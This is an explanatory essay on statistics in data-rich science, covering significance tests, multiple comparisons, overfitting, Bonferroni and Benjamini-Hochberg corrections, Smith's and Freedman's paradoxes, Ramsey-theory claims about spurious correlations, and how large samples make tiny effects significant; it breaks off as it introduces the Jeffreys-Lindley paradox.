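# Too much data and too few good models: overfitting and statistical significance in data-rich science

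## What it means to have too much data and too few models

Researchers in many sciences now have more data than they can explain. Records in genetics, particle physics, medicine and economics are far too large for anyone to read through, and a computer that searches them finds thousands of patterns. Many of these patterns pass statistical tests meant to distinguish real effects from flukes. Of those that pass, some matter, some are still flukes, and some are real but teach nobody anything. Researchers have too much data and too few models when they find such patterns but lack a good account of what produced the data, which leaves them little basis for deciding which patterns to believe.

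Statisticians developed significance tests in the 1920s and 1930s and have argued about them ever since. The debate over "big data" took its present form in 2008, when Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, published an essay on "the end of theory". Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns by adjusting itself to examples, has since spread through most of the sciences. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) gathered 4.9 million papers that mention a machine-learning technique in their title or abstract. They found that in health and the social sciences, techniques for predicting an outcome are displacing techniques for inference, which aim to explain it. However, they sorted techniques rather than studies, so a linear regression counts as inference even when it was used for prediction.

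### Eight tomato plants

A fictitious example introduces the vocabulary. A gardener numbers eight tomato plants along a bench, draws lots to decide which four get fertiliser, and measures all eight after six weeks.

| Plant | Fertiliser | Pot | Leaves | Height (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | clay | 14 | 61 |
| 2 | no | plastic | 11 | 52 |
| 3 | yes | plastic | 12 | 64 |
| 4 | no | clay | 15 | 57 |
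| 5 | no | plastic | 13 | 55 |
| 6 | yes | clay | 13 | 59 |
| 7 | yes | plastic | 16 | 68 |
| 8 | no | clay | 12 | 56 |

Each row is a case, which here is a plant but in other tables might be a patient or a particle collision. Each column is a variable, which is something the gardener recorded about each plant. The fertilised plants average 63 cm and the others 55 cm. This difference of 8 cm is the effect size.

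Perhaps the fertiliser did nothing and the lots happened to fall on four plants that would have grown tall anyway. That the fertiliser did nothing is the null hypothesis, the hypothesis a test is designed to reject, which usually states that there is no effect or no difference. There are 70 ways to pick four plants out of eight, and drawing lots made them all equally likely. If the null hypothesis is true, each plant would have reached the same height with or without fertiliser, so the gardener can calculate the difference that each of the 70 draws would have produced. Only two give a gap of 8 cm or more in either direction. One is the actual draw, in which the four tallest plants got fertiliser, and the other is the reverse, in which the four shortest did. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. In general, the p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed,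 if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold.

A result is statistically significant if its p-value falls below a threshold, often 0.05. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) insist that the threshold belongs to the design of the study and the p-value to its results. The researcher therefore has to fix the threshold beforehand. They also stress the "other assumptions" on which a p-value depends. If the gardener had fed the four plants that already looked strongest, the 70 draws would not have been equally likely, but the p-value would still have been 0.03 and would not have revealed the problem.

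Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if it exists. The gardener's test has little power. Its result is significant only if every fertilised plant outgrows every unfertilised one, because the next most extreme draw would have given a p-value of 4/70, just above 0.05. Suppose the fertiliser adds 8 cm and heights otherwise scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The test then detects the effect about half the time. If the fertiliser adds 4 cm, the test detects it about one time in seven. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even when two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, there is about one chance in three that one gives a significant result and the other does not.

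The gardener's p-value of 0.03 was calculated by assuming that the fertiliser does nothing, so it can't be the probability that the fertiliser does nothing. If the gardener had hummed to four plants instead of feeding them and got the same heights, the p-value would again be 0.03, but hardly anyone would conclude that humming probably works. The p-value also doesn't measure how much the fertiliser helps. Wasserstein and Lazar made both points for the American Statistical Association in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (2016), and added that a p-value near 0.05 is, on its own, only weak evidence against the null hypothesis.

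Researchers often misinterpret statistical significance. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, only 13.2% of psychology students understood that a significant result neither proves a hypothesis nor shows that it is probable. In another, 80% of research methods teachers gave at least one wrong answer to six similar questions. About a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students thought that statistical significance guarantees clinical significance. The exact percentages warrant some caution because the questions varied a lot and the reviewers found a wrong answer scored as correct in a few questionnaires.

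### Theories and statistical models

The gardener could summarise the table with the equation height = 55 + 8 × fertiliser, where "fertiliser" is 1 for a fed plant and 0 for the rest. This is a statistical model, an equation with parameters (here 55 and 8) that someone adjusts to fit data. The gardener could just as easily replace fertiliser with pot type, and the fitted equation would then predict that plants in plastic pots are 1.5 cm taller. The algebra gives no reason to consider one equation more sensible than the other.

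A theory is an account of what produces the data. The gardener might hold that the soil is short of nitrogen, which plants need to build the proteins that capture light. This theory makes predictions that are not in the table. Manure, which also contains nitrogen, should work as well, a fertiliser without nitrogen should do nothing, and plants in rich soil should hardly respond. If the manure fails, that is evidence against the theory. A good model rules out some outcomes, predicts new cases, and explains why they turn out as they do.

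Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016), in *Big data need big theory too*, ask for something similar in more formal terms. They hold that an acceptable theory must be mathematical, tie its terms to measurements, and make predictions that statistical analysis shows to agree with later measurements. They do not require it to identify an underlying cause. Newton gave the law by which gravity acts and declined to say what gravity is, and they count that as a model of good science. By this standard, a reader can explain a stone's fall by deriving it from a law that also covers the moon.

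In *A new kind of science*, Hansen and Succi (2026) give a rough measure of how much a model rules out. They divide the number of data points it fits by the number of parameters it needs, f = D/P. Newton's law needs one constant for apples, billiard balls and the moon. The Standard Model of particle physics has 19 free parameters, which some physicists find ugly. A model with enough parameters can fit anything. The mathematician John von Neumann boasted that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and wriggle its trunk with five. Large language models have more parameters than data points, on Hansen and Succi's account, so by this measure they should fail. Hansen and Succi concede that these models often work, so a model's success must depend on more than its number of parameters.

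In *The paradox of big data*, the economist Gary Smith (2020) argues that a pattern needs an underlying cause to give reliable predictions, but that the person using it doesn't need to know the cause. He imagines a thousand pebbles from a 3D printer that sets colour and texture independently. If the yellow ones happen to be bumpier, the pattern will fail on the next batch. If pebbles on a lake bed are yellow and bumpy for some geological reason, the pattern will hold, even for someone who doesn't know the reason. This argument partly supports searching data without a theory, but people who do so still have to distinguish patterns that have a cause from coincidences.

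### The argument

The case against searching data without a theory comes in several versions. Most of them fit the following steps.

1. Data grow faster than theories do.
2. Anyone who searches a large body of data will find many statistically significant patterns.
3. Most of these patterns are accidental, or real but uninformative.
4. Statistical significance alone cannot separate the patterns worth having from the rest.
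5. So something else must separate them, either a theory or fresh data.

The half of premise 1 about data is easy to support. Ekbia, Mattioli and colleagues (2015), in *Big data, bigger dilemmas*, cite an estimate that humanity accumulated 180 exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) between the invention of writing and 2006, and had 1,600 by 2011. The totals have grown since. But nobody keeps a comparable count of theories, so the comparison between data and theories is more an impression than a measurement. The later steps of the argument require only a lot of data and not much theory to go with it.

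Premise 2 follows almost directly from arithmetic. Scientific American's *Are Scientists Doing Too Much Research?* compares one person who claims to will a coin to land heads, and gets ten in a row, with a stadium of 20,000 baseball fans who each toss a coin ten times. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, so the result is surprising from one person, but about twenty people in the stadium should get it by luck.

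Premise 3 needs more defence, because it concerns what the world contains. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *no guru no method no teacher just nature garden forking paths* (2017), gives the best short reason for it: without a theory, or at least a decent hunch, a researcher is more or less picking possible effects at random, and most possible effects are small. Smith pictures a data miner who compares 10,000 heart-attack victims with 10,000 other people on 1,000 personal characteristics, and finds that the victims tend to like apples, have green eyes and write "great!" on Facebook. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, go further, claiming that false correlations multiply much faster than true ones as a data set grows. They do not say whether it grows by gaining cases or variables, which matters a good deal to their claim. Premise 3 is very plausible where there are few real effects and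 many candidates, but it could well be false in a field where thousands of variables each have a small real influence.

The reason for premise 4 is that a fluke that passes the test looks just like a discovery that passes it. Searching also breaks one of the test's assumptions, because it selects results for their small p-values. Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value has its intended meaning only if nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. I suspect most doubts about the argument will rightly focus on this premise.

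A researcher who knows that a search involved a million comparisons can require a much smaller p-value, which filters out many of the patterns that arise by chance. Patterns that are real but uninformative can still pass this stricter threshold.

People who accept this argument disagree about whether to rely on theory or fresh data. Smith prefers theory and gives aspirin as an example. Doctors knew that blood clots can trigger heart attacks and that aspirin inhibits clotting, so they had a reason to expect a benefit before they ran a five-year trial on 22,000 physicians. The placebo group had more than three times as many fatal heart attacks. Fresh data can test a pattern even when there is no theory behind it. A data-mining program once linked American stock prices to the daily high temperature in Curtin, Australia, but the link proved useless for predicting new prices.

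### Four kinds of abundance

"Too much data" can mean several things, and the gardener's table can grow in four ways that cause different trouble.

- More variables: with enough columns, some will match the outcome by chance.
- More cases: with enough rows, even a trivial difference becomes significant.
- More flexible models: an equation with enough freedom fits the accidents of one data set, and so predicts new data worse than a less closely fitted one would. This is overfitting.
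- More possible analyses: with enough ways to examine the same table, one of them is likely to give a significant result.

The first kind does not require an enormous table. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) describes simulations with 60 cases and either 800 or 6,400 variables, in which unrelated variables showed strong correlations. More cases would have weakened those correlations, but with enough cases, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. If the gardener had 25,000 plants with the same scatter in height, a gap of one millimetre between the two groups would be significant, but it would not justify buying fertiliser.

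Overfitting can happen on the original bench. A curve with eight adjustable parameters can pass exactly through all eight heights, plotted in order from plant 1 to plant 8, but the same curve predicts a height of minus 247 cm for a ninth plant.

The fourth kind needs no new data. The gardener could count leaves instead of measuring height, or look only at the clay pots. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* gives the example of a researcher who asks whether Democrats and Republicans do differently on a mathematics test when its questions concern healthcare or the military. An effect only among men would fit the researcher's theory, but so would a huge number of other comparisons. Even a single test can mislead if the researcher chose it based on a look at the data.

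The opposite view is that enough data make theory unnecessary, because a correlation that predicts reliably is useful even if no one can explain it. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) traces this idea from Anderson's essay to scientists and philosophers who expect machine learning to find patterns without prior assumptions about what produced them.

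## More variables: how searching a wide table finds patterns by chance

Suppose the gardener draws lots 100 more times, does nothing to the plants, and records each draw in the table as a new column of yeses and noes. Each draw has 2 chances in 70 of separating the four tallest plants from the four shortest, so about three of the new columns should separate them. Each of those columns would have a p-value of 0.03, the same as the fertiliser, despite having nothing to do with how tomatoes grow.

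### How many flukes to expect

A test with a threshold of 0.05 gives a significant result 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. (In a table as small as the gardener's it does so less often, because the p-value can take only a few values.) Someone who tests m variables unrelated to the outcome should therefore expect about 0.05m false positives. That is one from 20 variables, 50 from 1,000 and 5,000 from 100,000. This average holds even if the variables are correlated with one another. Correlation only affects how the false positives cluster. For example, ten copies of the same column give either ten false positives or none. If the variables are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m, or 40% for ten variables, 64% for twenty and more than 99% for a hundred.

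Readers can use this arithmetic to check a published search, as Smith does with a study of bitcoin by the economists Liu and Tsyvinski. They estimated 810 relationships between bitcoin's daily returns and a wide variety of other variables, including the share prices of companies that make cardboard boxes. They found 63 that were significant at a threshold of 0.10, fewer than the 81 or so expected from random numbers.

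The harm false positives do depends on how many true positives accompany them. Suppose ten variables affect the outcome, the researcher doesn't know which ten, and the study has 80% power to detect each one.

| Candidate variables | True effects found | False positives | Share of significant results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 499.5 | 1.6% |
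| 100,000 | 8 | 4,999.5 | 0.16% |

The test has the same power and threshold in every row, so a significant result always multiplies the odds that an effect is real by the power divided by the threshold, 0.8/0.05, or 16. In the search of 1,000 candidates, the odds rise from 10 to 990 to 160 to 990. In the search of 100,000, the odds start so low that they are still low after being multiplied by 16.

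In 2005 the epidemiologist Ioannidis, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave the general formula. If R is the ratio of real relationships to non-existent ones among those that a field tests, then:

share of significant results that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + threshold)

Most statistically significant results in a field are true only if power × R is larger than the significance threshold, where R is the ratio of real to nonexistent effects among those tested. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, the field needs at least one real effect for every 16 nonexistent ones. Ioannidis estimates that if a treatment had an even chance of working beforehand, a positive result from a well-run randomised trial is right about 85% of the time, even with some bias in the analysis. In a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which ten matter, with 60% power, a positive result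 is right 12 times in 10,000.

The best statistical argument for having a theory is that it raises R before anyone runs a test. The doctors who gave aspirin to prevent heart attacks had one candidate and a good reason to choose it, so they didn't need nearly as small a p-value as somebody comparing 1,000 personal characteristics.

### Smith's paradox of big data

Smith calls his version of the problem the paradox of big data. Data mining is most tempting when there are many variables to search, but the more variables it searches, the more likely a pattern it finds is a coincidence. He tested this on artificial data, where he knew the right answer.

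In each run, a computer filled a table with random numbers, so the columns were unrelated. It then calculated an outcome from five of the columns, each of which had a substantial effect, and added random noise. These five were the true variables. The rest, which Smith calls nuisance variables, had no effect.

He then searched the table by forward stepwise regression, which starts with an empty equation and adds whichever candidate variable has the lowest p-value, provided it is below 0.05. It then refits the equation and repeats the search until no remaining candidate qualifies. This is a shortcut, because there are more than 10^23 ways to choose up to ten variables from 1,000, too many for any computer to try. Smith ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of table width and length. He used half the cases to fit the equation and the other half to test its predictions.

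His tables give the share of the selected variables that were noise:

| Cases used for fitting | 10 candidates | 50 candidates | 100 candidates | 500 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 52% | 78% | 97% | 98% |
| 100 | 6% | 37% | 60% | 96% | 97% |
| 500 | 5% | 32% | 50% | 88% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 31% | 49% | 86% | 94% |

The risk of finding patterns by chance rises with the number of variables and falls with the number of cases. Smith obscures the effect of having more cases at one point, where he writes that an equation built from 100 noise variables fitted 1,000 cases perfectly, with a correlation of 1.000 between predicted and actual values. His table gives 0.164 for that combination. The perfect fit came from 1,000 variables and 100 cases.

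More cases help only up to a point. With 100 candidate variables, going from 500 cases to 1,000 hardly changes the result, because with 500 the search already finds all five true variables nearly every time. Each of the 95 noise variables still has a one in twenty chance of passing the threshold, which adds 4.75 false findings on average. Noise therefore makes up about 49% of the variables selected (4.75 of 9.75), and adding cases can't lower that share much while the threshold stays at 0.05.

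Smith also argues that noise variables crowd out true ones. With 100 cases and 100 candidate variables, the search missed at least one true variable in 50.2% of runs and at least two in 16.0%. But his tables suggest that crowding explains the smaller part of these misses. When the five true variables were the only candidates, the search still missed an average of half a variable per run, compared with about 0.7 with 95 noise variables added. Most of the loss came from a lack of statistical power, and it disappeared with 500 cases.

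A high share of noise variables need not ruin the predictions either. With 1,000 cases and 100 candidates, half the variables in the equation were noise, but its predictions for cases not used in fitting had a correlation of 0.632 with the actual values, compared with 0.645 for an equation chosen from the five true variables alone. The noise variables did little damage because their coefficients were small. The damage was severe when the table had far more variables than cases. With 50 cases and 1,000 candidates, the correlation was 1.000 for the cases used in fitting and 0.097 for the others.

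Statisticians knew the basic result long before anyone spoke of big data. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, ran a similar simulation and found that in most samples a large percentage of the selected variables were noise, particularly when there were many candidate variables relative to the number of cases.

### Freedman's paradox

Smith usually searched data that contained real relationships. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how good an equation can look when there are none. He ran his demonstration ten times, and Alexej repeated it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox* (2017).

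Each table has 100 cases, with 50 variables and an outcome that are all independent random numbers. The analyst first fits an equation for the outcome using all 50 variables. An overall F test then checks whether the variables together predict the outcome better than unrelated ones would. Its p-value averages 0.50, as it should when the null hypothesis is true. Next the analyst keeps only the variables whose own p-values are below 0.25, about a dozen, and fits a new equation to the same cases. The overall p-value now averages 0.011.

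The new equation fits less well than the old one: it accounts for 31% of the variation in the outcome, while the full set of 50 variables accounted for 50%. But a dozen random variables chosen in advance would account for only about 12%, and the F test assumes that the analyst chose the variables in advance. The test does not adjust for the 38 or so variables that the analyst tried and dropped.

Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, examined how the same habit affects confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of studies. They generated tables of 40 cases and 20 noise variables, ran a stepwise search with an entry threshold of 0.15, and computed an interval for each selected variable. The true effect was always zero, but the intervals contained zero only 41.9% of the time.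 With an entry threshold of 0.05, the intervals would never contain zero, because a variable would enter the equation only if its interval excluded zero.

Selection also distorts estimates of real effects. When Lukacs and colleagues added a variable with a true coefficient of 0.05, the search selected it mostly in samples where chance made its effect look larger, and the average estimate after selection was 0.168, more than three times the true value. They don't blame stepwise regression in particular, because choosing any single best model from a small sample has much the same effect. Averaging over many models, weighted by how well each fits, brought the coverage of the intervals for the noise variables back to about 95%.

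Freedman concluded that in a world of many unrelated variables and no clear prior specification, uncritical use of standard methods produces "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power". The analyst in his example uses the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, find this mistake in many fields, including drug trials where researchers pick out the patients who seemed to benefit, then test the benefit in those same patients.

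### Stricter thresholds

The standard response is to use a stricter threshold when running many tests. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. If the original threshold is 0.05, each of m tests then has a 0.05/m chance of a false positive. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false positive is at most 0.05.

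This is a demanding standard, and Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a looser one. Instead of trying to avoid every false positive, they limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank i with i × 0.05/m.
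3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and declare that result and all those ranked above it significant.

Their example comes from a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. The trial made 15 comparisons of deaths, bleeding and other events. These are the six smallest p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
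|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0033 | 0.0200 |

Three more p-values fall below 0.05, though not below their Benjamini-Hochberg limits, and the last six are all above 0.3. An analyst who makes no correction for multiple tests reports nine significant differences, one who uses Bonferroni reports three, and one who uses Benjamini-Hochberg reports four. The fourth difference, a lower death rate in hospital, is the one patients would care about most.

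The Bonferroni guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another, but the guarantee that Benjamini and Hochberg proved requires independent tests, and 15 outcomes measured on the same patients are hardly independent. As Grosso and colleagues explain, later work extended the proof to tests with a certain kind of positive dependence, and an adjusted version of the procedure covers any dependence. The adjustment divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.3 for 15 tests. The limit at rank 4 then drops to 0.004, and the result on deaths is no longer significant.

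Even when its conditions hold, the false discovery rate is an average over many studies, so a particular list of 20 discoveries may contain no false positives or five. Grosso and colleagues recommend using the rate for screening, where later work will eliminate the false leads, and prefer the stricter standard for a final claim of discovery. Physicists use trial factors and geneticists use a genome-wide threshold to be strict about large searches.

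A stricter threshold reduces power. In the earlier example of ten real effects among 100,000 candidates, Bonferroni lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0000005. For the usual kinds of test, power then falls from 80% to about 1%, so the study will probably miss all ten effects. The researcher can restore the power to 80% by collecting 4.4 times as many cases. The study should then find eight of the ten, and the expected number of false positives is 0.05 instead of 5,000. For 1,000 candidates, the researcher needs 3.1 times as many cases. Multiplying the number of candidates by 100 therefore raises the number of cases needed by only about 40%.

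This weakens the argument against searching without a theory. A researcher can search a very wide table and still limit chance patterns, provided the table has enough rows and the researcher counts every test, including the unsuccessful ones.

### What Smith's result depends on

Smith's design makes the outlook worse than it has to be, partly because the number of true variables stays at five while the number of candidates rises to 1,000. Every added candidate is therefore noise, and the share of noise among the selected variables approaches 100%. If one candidate in ten were real regardless of the total, a search of 1,000 candidates with 80% power and a threshold of 0.05 would give 80 true positives and 45 false ones, and a search of 100,000 would give 8,000 and 4,500. In both cases, 64% of the significant results are true.

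So a wider table is worse only if the new columns are poorer than the old ones. They often will be, since researchers tend to record first whatever they have reason to think matters, and a database of everything that is easy to collect will contain a lot of junk. But this depends on the subject, and a simulation can't establish it.

The other feature is the entry threshold, which stays at 0.05 no matter how many candidates there are. Smith attributes his results to data mining in general rather than to stepwise regression, and he is mostly right. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would by itself let in about 50 of 995 noise variables alongside the five true ones, so about 91% of the selected variables would be noise, compared with 94% in his table.

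Stepwise regression accounts for the remainder. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992; a different Freedman) explain in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression* that each noise variable admitted to the equation accounts for a little of the scatter in the outcome, so the procedure underestimates the remaining scatter and admits the next variable too easily. They put the danger point at about one variable for every four cases, and Smith's tables agree closely. Given only noise, the procedure selected 5.3 of 100 candidates with 500 cases, close to the expected five. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 cases, it selected 74 instead of 50. With 500 candidates and only 100 cases, it selected 98, nearly as many as the equation could hold.

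A Bonferroni threshold would have excluded nearly all the noise variables. For 1,000 candidates it is 0.00005, at which 995 noise variables produce an average of 0.05 false positives. To pass, a variable needs an estimated effect about four standard errors from zero (the standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate). With 1,000 cases, even the weakest true variable that Smith's design allows should have an estimated effect at least six standard errors from zero. The search would nearly always select exactly the five true variables, and the noise share would drop from 94% to about 1%. With 100 cases, the weakest true variables would have estimated effects only two or three standard errors from zero, and the same threshold would reject many of them. His simulations are therefore a good argument against searching a wide table with few cases, but a weak one when there are many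 cases.

There is also evidence from real data in finance, the source of several of Smith's cautionary tales. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) describes a mechanical search for ratios of accounting figures that would have predicted stock returns between 1963 and 1980. The best performers included ratios based on company investment, external financing and accruals, themes that finance researchers published only decades later. One group of strategies bet against companies whose assets had grown quickly. These strategies earned 1.05 times as much from 1981 to 2004 as in the search period, and about a third as much from 2005 to 2022, perhaps because investors had caught on. Still, a pattern found without a theory had lasted for decades in data not used to find it, unlike the pattern involving the daily temperature in Curtin.

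### Patterns that have to exist

Smith presents his simulations as support for a broader claim by Calude and Longo (2016). In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, they use a mathematical proof to argue that every sufficiently large database must contain regularities, whatever it records, and that most of these regularities are meaningless. They object to Anderson's idea that correlations in huge databases can replace theory, not to data mining itself.

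The proof draws on Ramsey theory, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, which studies how large a structure must be before some kind of order becomes unavoidable. In the classic example, any party of six people includes three who have all met before or three who are all strangers to one another. One guest, Ann, must either have met at least three of the other five guests or be a stranger to at least three. If she has met three, say Bob, Carol and Dan, there are two possibilities. If any two of them have met each other, those two and Ann are three acquaintances. If no two of them have met, Bob, Carol and Dan are three strangers. The same reasoning applies, with acquaintances and strangers swapped, if there are three guests Ann has not met.

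Strings of digits behave similarly. In the string 01100110, no three equal digits are evenly spaced. Adding a 0 to the end gives evenly spaced zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9, while adding a 1 gives evenly spaced ones in positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain three evenly spaced equal digits. By van der Waerden's theorem, for any number k, every string beyond a certain length contains k evenly spaced equal digits. Ramsey's theorem guarantees similar patterns in relationships among pairs, triples or larger groups of records, however the analyst decides which records count as related. Calude and Longo treat each of these unavoidable patterns as a correlation that a data miner might find and mistake for a law.

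They still have to show that most correlations are spurious, which requires defining "spurious". Whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on a theory of what causes what. They want a definition that doesn't need such a theory, so they call a correlation spurious if it appears in a "randomly" generated database.

The last step shows that nearly all databases are random, in the sense that they cannot be compressed much. A string is compressible if some computer program shorter than the string can produce it. A million alternating zeros and ones are highly compressible, because a very short program can print them. Most strings are not, because there are too few short programs. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,024 compresses by more than ten digits. Mathematicians call the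 incompressible strings algorithmically random. As n grows, the proportion of strings that can be shortened by any fixed percentage falls towards zero, so almost every large database is random. Since even a random database contains regularities, Calude and Longo conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious.

The theorems are correct, and they refute the belief that a regularity in a large database must reflect a law. But a working scientist can learn much less from them than the conclusion suggests.

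The guaranteed patterns are tiny compared with the data. Paul Erdős proved in 1947 that a party of a million guests need not contain even 40 who are all acquainted or all strangers. A binary string must be 1,132 digits long before it is guaranteed to contain six equal digits at equal distances. The theorem guarantees only one such set of six, but a random string of that length contains about 4,000. Data miners need to know how many patterns to expect by chance, which they can calculate with ordinary probability. Smith calculates, for instance, that 1,000 coin tosses have a 62% chance of including ten or more identical results in a row, though no theorem guarantees such a run.

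The guaranteed patterns also differ from those that scientists usually report. A correlation between height and fertiliser summarises every plant in the table. Ramsey's theorem guarantees only that some small group of records will be uniform, and does not constrain the rest of the table. In the lecture *Ramsey Theory and Big Data*, Pawliuk (2018) describes joint work with the data scientist M. Waddell that set out to build on Calude and Longo's idea. Pawliuk asks what evenly spaced equal digits would mean in a real data set, and leaves the question open.

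Pawliuk puts the theory to more practical use. A result from 1959 says that at a large party, at least about a quarter of all possible trios must consist of three acquaintances or three strangers. That share can serve as a baseline, so that only an excess over it needs explaining. He applies this to the 435 members of the US Congress in 1984, treating two members as connected if they voted alike often enough. If a coin toss decided whether each pair had met, the expected share would also be a quarter, so by this measure random data contain about as little order as possible.

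The most serious gap in the counting argument is the step from "most possible databases" to "most actual databases". The argument treats every string of digits as equally likely, but real data don't arise that way. Calude and Longo themselves cite a test in which the best compression software shrank files by 13.6% on average, and calculate that a random string of 2,048 digits has less than one chance in 10^82 of shrinking that much. Real files are full of structure because something with structure produced them, such as a language, a camera or an economy. Such files are rare among all possible strings, but that is no reason to think the patterns in them are accidental.

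Their definition of "spurious" has a related weakness. It is reasonable if it covers only correlations in databases that really are random, but then it doesn't apply to a hospital's records. If it covers any correlation of a kind that could also turn up in random data, it is far too broad. For example, a lighthouse that flashes every ten seconds produces equally spaced ones in a log of its light, and every long string of random digits contains short runs of equally spaced ones too. Under this broad reading, the lighthouse's pattern would count as spurious even though a motor causes it.

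Like Succi and Coveney, Calude and Longo write about the size of a database without separating its rows from its columns. For the correlations that scientists calculate, extra columns tend to make the strongest accidental correlation stronger, while extra rows tend to make it weaker. If a table has 1,000 columns unrelated to the outcome, the strongest accidental correlation is typically about 0.33 with 100 rows and about 0.003 with a million.

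## More cases: why almost any difference becomes significant

Adding rows to a table weakens accidental correlations, but it also lets a test detect real differences that are too small to matter.

### How significance grows with the number of cases

To test whether an average differs from zero, a researcher divides it by its standard error. The result, z, is the number of standard errors between the estimate and the null hypothesis. A z beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at a threshold of 0.05. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual cases divided by the square root of their number, n, so:

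z = √n × (average / standard deviation)

Suppose the true average is 0.01 standard deviations from zero. For the height of adult men, that would be less than a millimetre. The effect is the same in every row of this table:

| Cases | Typical z | p-value at that z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 10^−23 |

*Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* (Shalizi, 2015) shows that the same thing happens with differences between groups, regression coefficients, and any test whose power approaches 100% as data accumulate. The p-value eventually shrinks exponentially as cases are added, and in the example above it falls by a factor of ten with about every 46,000 extra cases. A p-value therefore depends on the number of cases and the precision of the measurements as well as the size of the effect. The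 variable with the smaller of two p-values in a table may have the smaller effect, measured more precisely.

The medical statistician Joseph Berkson pointed this out in 1938, as Spanos recounts in *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem* (2023). Berkson was writing about the chi-square test, which checks whether counts fit a hypothesis. With around 200,000 observations, he wrote, the test's p-value will fall below any usual threshold, and if researchers know the result in advance, "it is no test at all". Ronald Fisher, who did much to popularise significance tests, had described the same fact as an advantage three years earlier, because a larger experiment can detect smaller departures from the null hypothesis.

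### Real differences that may not matter

The significant results in the table above are not false positives. If the null hypothesis is exactly true and the test's assumptions hold, z stays near zero however many cases there are, so false positives are no more common with a million cases than with a hundred. Because a larger study has more power, a significant result from a million cases is, if anything, more likely to reflect a real difference than one from a hundred, though that difference may be negligible.

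The null hypothesis can be exactly true in the gardener's experiment, because an inert fertiliser has no effect on any plant. It is rarely exactly true when researchers compare groups they didn't form at random. Cat owners and dog owners, for example, probably differ at least slightly in average height, income and almost anything else. The psychologist Paul Meehl called this tendency for almost everything to be related the crud factor.

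Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013), in *Too Big to Fail*, examined the problem in information systems research, where the internet has given researchers samples of well over 10,000. They surveyed papers with large samples and found that many supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a regression coefficient. The sign shows whether a variable raises or lowers a price, for instance, but not whether it does so by a cent or a hundred dollars. They demonstrated their recommended remedies on more than 300,000 camera sales on eBay. In a simple test on that many sales, a variable is significant even if it accounts for only 0.0013% of the variation in price.

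Spanos gives an example from an economic study by Abouk and colleagues, which used millions of records and compared 42 pairs of averages. In one pair, both averages are printed as 2.51, but the p-value is 0.0056. The difference is presumably in the digits the table leaves out. Spanos calls such results spurious, but if the test's assumptions hold, the difference is probably real but very small.

That condition matters more as the sample grows. *Minor Issues Escalated to Critical Levels in Large Samples* (2024) describes simulations in which more cases amplified two common violations of a test's assumptions until the test gave wrong answers. Suppose the gardener's ruler reads one millimetre too high, but only for the fertilised plants. The fault makes no practical difference with eight plants, but with 100,000, an inert fertiliser would nearly always appear to have a significant effect.

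### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

The same p-value can be evidence for an effect in a small study and evidence against one in a large study. The statistician Harold Jeffreys described the basis of this result in 1939, and Dennis Lindley presented it as a paradox in 1957. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2014) explains how it works.

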